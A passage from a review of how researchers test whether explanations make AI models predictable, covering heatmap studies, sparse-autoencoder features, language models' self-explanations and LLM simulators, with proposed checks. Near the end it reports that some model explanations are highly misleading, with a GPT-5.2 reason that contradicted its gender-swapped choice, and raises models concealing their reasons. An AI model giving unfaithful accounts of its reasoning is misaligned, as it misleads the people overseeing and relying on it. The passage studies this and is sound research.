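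Because of these differences, we can't tell whether CRAFT's first result depended on its presentation, the choice of photographs, the participants or chance. The same uncertainty applies to VisionLogic, which no other group in these studies has tested. In both papers, the researchers' own method performed best on the huskies.

The fox result has been more stable. Researchers have now tested six heatmap methods, ACE, CRAFT and VisionLogic on some version of that task, and none of these methods has raised accuracy above the baseline.

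### Skewed scores and statistical tests

Geng and colleagues also question the statistics in earlier work with this protocol. Colin and colleagues used analysis of variance and Tukey's test, which assume that the scores within each group roughly follow a bell curve and that all groups have about the same spread. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so when many people do well, their scores cluster near that limit and the distribution becomes lopsided.

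Geng and colleagues found this in their own data. The scores departed significantly from a bell curve in all five groups on the otters and beavers, and in three of the five groups on each of the other tasks. On the otters and beavers, the spread of scores also differed between groups, because nearly everyone who trained with VisionLogic had an almost perfect score.

They therefore switched to tests that compare the ranks of people's scores instead of their averages. The Kruskal–Wallis test checks whether any group differs from the others, and Dunn's test then compares the groups in pairs. They also used a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows. With that stricter threshold and as few as 18 people in a group, the tests could easily miss a modest benefit.

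Geng and colleagues did not reanalyse the 2022 data, where the problem may be milder. Average accuracy in those groups was mostly between 55% and 85%, so scores had more room to vary below 100%, and the groups were nearly equal in size, which makes analysis of variance less sensitive to skewed scores. Grad-CAM's husky result (p < .001) would probably remain significant under a different test. SmoothGrad's result on the huskies (p = .034) and Integrated Gradients' on the leaves (p = .03) are less secure. If the Integrated Gradients result did not hold, the clearest counterexample to the proposed similarity threshold would be gone, but the Saliency and SmoothGrad results would still show that heatmaps can help on the leaves.

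## Applying the test to model features and language models

In the 2022 experiment and its reruns, people tried to predict a classifier's label for a new photograph. Hase and Bansal call this forward simulation. If people succeed, they have learned a rule that works on inputs like those in the test. Researchers also use two other kinds of prediction, which support different claims.

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. For example, a model decides that a patient has heart disease, and the person predicts its answer for a patient who differs only in age. Success supports a claim only about what this decision depends on.

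In feature prediction, a person predicts whether, or where, one internal part of the model will respond to a new input. Success shows that people can recognise what activates that part. As Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, it doesn't show that the part affects the model's output. Someone could know which photographs activate a "fox ear" feature and still be unable to predict when the network will answer "red fox".

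### Predicting where a feature responds

A single unit of a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features in combinations of units. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations x as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … Researchers train it to keep almost all the weights z at zero for any one input, hoping that each pattern d will stand for one recognisable thing.

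In earlier tests, people saw some images that activate a feature strongly and some that barely activate it, then chose which of two new images would activate it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected that people could answer by elimination, ruling out the new image that resembled the barely activating ones. So they replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the feature's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should then have scored 50%, as they would by guessing, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

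In an earlier study, the same ResNet50 and transformer scored 83% and 80%. Those scores are 23 and about 26 points above the new baselines, so subtracting the baselines puts the transformer ahead. But if the gain is measured as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, both networks come to about 57%. The control shows that the raw scores aren't comparable, but it doesn't establish which network is easier to interpret.

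In the new task, a person studies nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps of where the feature responds in each, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then click on the spot in a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond, so there is no wrong option to eliminate.

The score compares the click with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of heatmap pixels with lower values than the clicked pixel, and m the share with values below the heatmap's mean. A click at the mean scores 0.5, and a click above it scores 0.5 + 0.5(p − m)/(1 − m). With m = 0.70 and p = 0.94, the score is 0.90.

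Under this formula, someone who clicks at random scores 0.75 − 0.5m on average, or 0.40 in this example, rather than the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues treat as chance. The average is even lower for features that respond in a small area, because m is higher for them, so scores are not quite as comparable between features as Colin and colleagues intended.

They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which learn from large collections without category labels and serve many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. For each of 559 photographs, they tested people on the three features that mattered most to the network's classification. In a second task, people described features in words, and another network measured how well the descriptions matched the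 images. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | Location score (%) | Match of description to images | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

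All four foundation models scored significantly below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. The comparison includes only one supervised network, and it uses features that matter for naming ImageNet categories, which may favor a network trained on labels. The confidence ratings are a clearer reason for caution, because people were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features even though DINOv2 had the lowest location score.

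Models whose features respond in small, concentrated areas scored higher (ρ = 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings). ImageNet accuracy did not correlate significantly with the location score (ρ = −0.48, p = .33). Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is independent of capability, but with six models only a very strong correlation could have reached significance.

### Predictable features in untrained networks

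People can also predict features of language models. For each of 56 features from a small language model, Paulo and Belrose looked at sets of five short texts, four of which activated the feature. They picked the odd one out 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were their own test subjects, so other people might do worse. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, ranked the features in much the same order (a correlation of 0.85).

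A feature can be predictable without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which highlighted words in other texts would activate it. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular words, which makes them easy to describe.

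Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, held some of a sparse autoencoder's components at or near their random starting values, and the interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the data, three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar problem for image models, where several automatic scores failed to distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations.

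These studies mean that researchers can't credit a feature test's score to what the model has learned without also testing an untrained network. The studies didn't use the clicking task, so they don't overturn its results.

### Language models' explanations of their own answers

A language model's explanation of its answer may not describe how the model reached that answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations still help people predict what the model will do. They collected answers to yes-or-no questions with two kinds of explanation: a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer, and a post-hoc justification, which is written afterwards. They then altered the questions in seven ways, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?"

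In the human part of the study, 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer the altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate, and the small gain in accuracy may come from seeing each question a second time. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer.

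Language models acting as judges gained far more from the same kinds of explanation, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The judges could apparently decline to guess. On one type of question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing. An explanation could raise such a score just by prompting more guesses. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by requiring a prediction for every input. The judges' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

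A larger study has a better control. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly real records that differed in at most two details. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, predicted the answers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that explanations deliver:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

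For example, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% counts as a gain of 30%. Unlike the 2022 Utility score, this measure has the same maximum whatever the baseline. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for Gemma 3 from 35.0% to 33.2%. Across the five families, the replacement explanations kept 88–95% of the gain. A model's own explanation contains some extra information about that model, but most of the gain comes from reasons another model could have given.

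Between 6% and 15% of explanations from the models the researchers examined were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

### Attributions and rationales compared

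*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared these self-written rationales with feature attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. An attribution method altered pieces of each passage to find which ones most influenced the answer. A template then turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on…", followed by the relevant text. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the range across the three models.

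| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc justification | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Chain of thought did much better than post-hoc justification here, but the two had performed about equally in the January study. So the ranking of explanations depends on the questions people or judges have to answer.

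Some of the chain-of-thought gain looks like leakage. One follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the rationale already stated that the passage doesn't mention such an office. Without learning anything about how the model reads, the judge could predict that it would give no answer. Hong and Roth also had the judge use one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama.

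They have one piece of evidence that leakage does not fully account for their results. When they trained smaller models to imitate the originals, chain of thought was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved the imitation, even though the smaller models saw no explanations at test time.

### Language models in place of people

Researchers use LLM simulators mainly because studies with people are slow and expensive. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, collected 10,000 predictions for each combination of method and prompt type. At the 2022 experiment's rate of 21 predictions per person, a human study of the same size would need almost 500 people for each combination.

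Poché and colleagues repeated and extended *ConSim*, the earlier adaptation of the 2022 protocol to language models. A simulator reads 20 texts and a classifier's prediction for each, with or without explanations, then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. The classifiers sort film reviews, news stories, short biographies and expressions of emotion. The classifiers are wrong on half of the selected texts, so a simulator that always gives the true label should score 0.5.

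In one condition, the simulators received only a task description and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, yet they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score 0.7, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if they matched every correct prediction. Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves. The shared errors probably come from ambiguous texts or doubtful labels, on which two language models can easily make the same choice.

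Adding explanations changed scores little. For three of the four simulators, concept-based explanations usually raised scores by one to three percentage points, and for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of explanation lowered them. One method described the class "dentist" with words about dentistry and teeth, while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it, yet both averaged 0.712 on that set of classes. Explicitly instructing simulators to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered scores.

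*ConSim* had tried to block this shortcut by replacing class names with codes such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues tested this with an empty explanation that links each code to its real name, for example "Class_0" to "surgeon", without describing how the classifier recognises surgeons. It scored higher than every real explanation method. The best real method scored 0.022 lower than the empty explanation, and giving no explanation scored 0.138 lower. When the class names were visible, the empty explanation barely helped. A real method can therefore get much of its score by revealing what the codes mean. Disguising the names wouldn't solve this, because words such as "scalpel" and "hospital" would also reveal the class.

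The safeguards in the 2022 human experiment don't prevent either shortcut. Hiding explanations at test time doesn't stop the codes from working, because a simulator can learn their meaning during the study phase. Balancing correct and incorrect predictions doesn't stop a simulator that makes the same mistakes as the classifier. The experiment also relied on Mechanical Turk workers knowing little botany, whereas a language model has some knowledge of almost any common classification task.

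These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of explanations. They might also solve the task better without explanations.

### Checks for a claim of interpretability

These failures suggest six checks that anyone who claims to have made a model predictable should report.

- **A no-explanation baseline.** People or simulators should also make predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations. Otherwise, a score of 70% may only reflect what they already knew.
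- **A non-informative control.** Another group should receive something that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model, such as the 2022 control map. Borrowed explanations are a stricter variant for language models, since they separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of one model. For features, the equivalent is an untrained network.
- **A label-leakage baseline.** This is an explanation that reveals only the answer or the meaning of a code. A method that can't beat it hasn't shown that it conveys anything more.
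- **Explanations hidden at test.** In counterfactual simulation, the explanation of the original input has to stay visible, but the altered input should come without one.
- **Many cases where the model errs.** Researchers should report accuracy on these cases separately. On one set of film reviews, simulators gave the true label more than 90% of the time and matched the classifier only about half the time. The overall score would not reveal that they were missing nearly all its errors.
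- **Unseen inputs.** Test cases should differ from those in the study phase. For simulators, the task itself should preferably be new, because they may have met well-known datasets during training.

Studies with simulators also need several different ones, as the Llama result shows, and a comparison with people if the claim is about people.

### What the checks can't establish

An explanation can pass all six checks and still identify the wrong cause. Suppose every husky in a set of photographs stands on grass and wears a collar. If the network uses only the grass, an explanation that mentions only the collar will produce good predictions. The test would expose the mistake only if it included a photograph such as a husky with a collar on snow.

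Researchers can test a feature's causal effect more directly by changing the feature inside the network and observing the output. These tests also need controls. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 on such a test, and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

Good predictions in one setting don't guarantee good predictions elsewhere. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations produced 43% of the possible improvement on diabetes records but only 6% on moral dilemmas. The models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results don't show whether explanations would remain useful if a model were trying to conceal its reasons. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting the model's decision process. A test based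 on average accuracy can miss a misrepresentation that matters only in rare cases.
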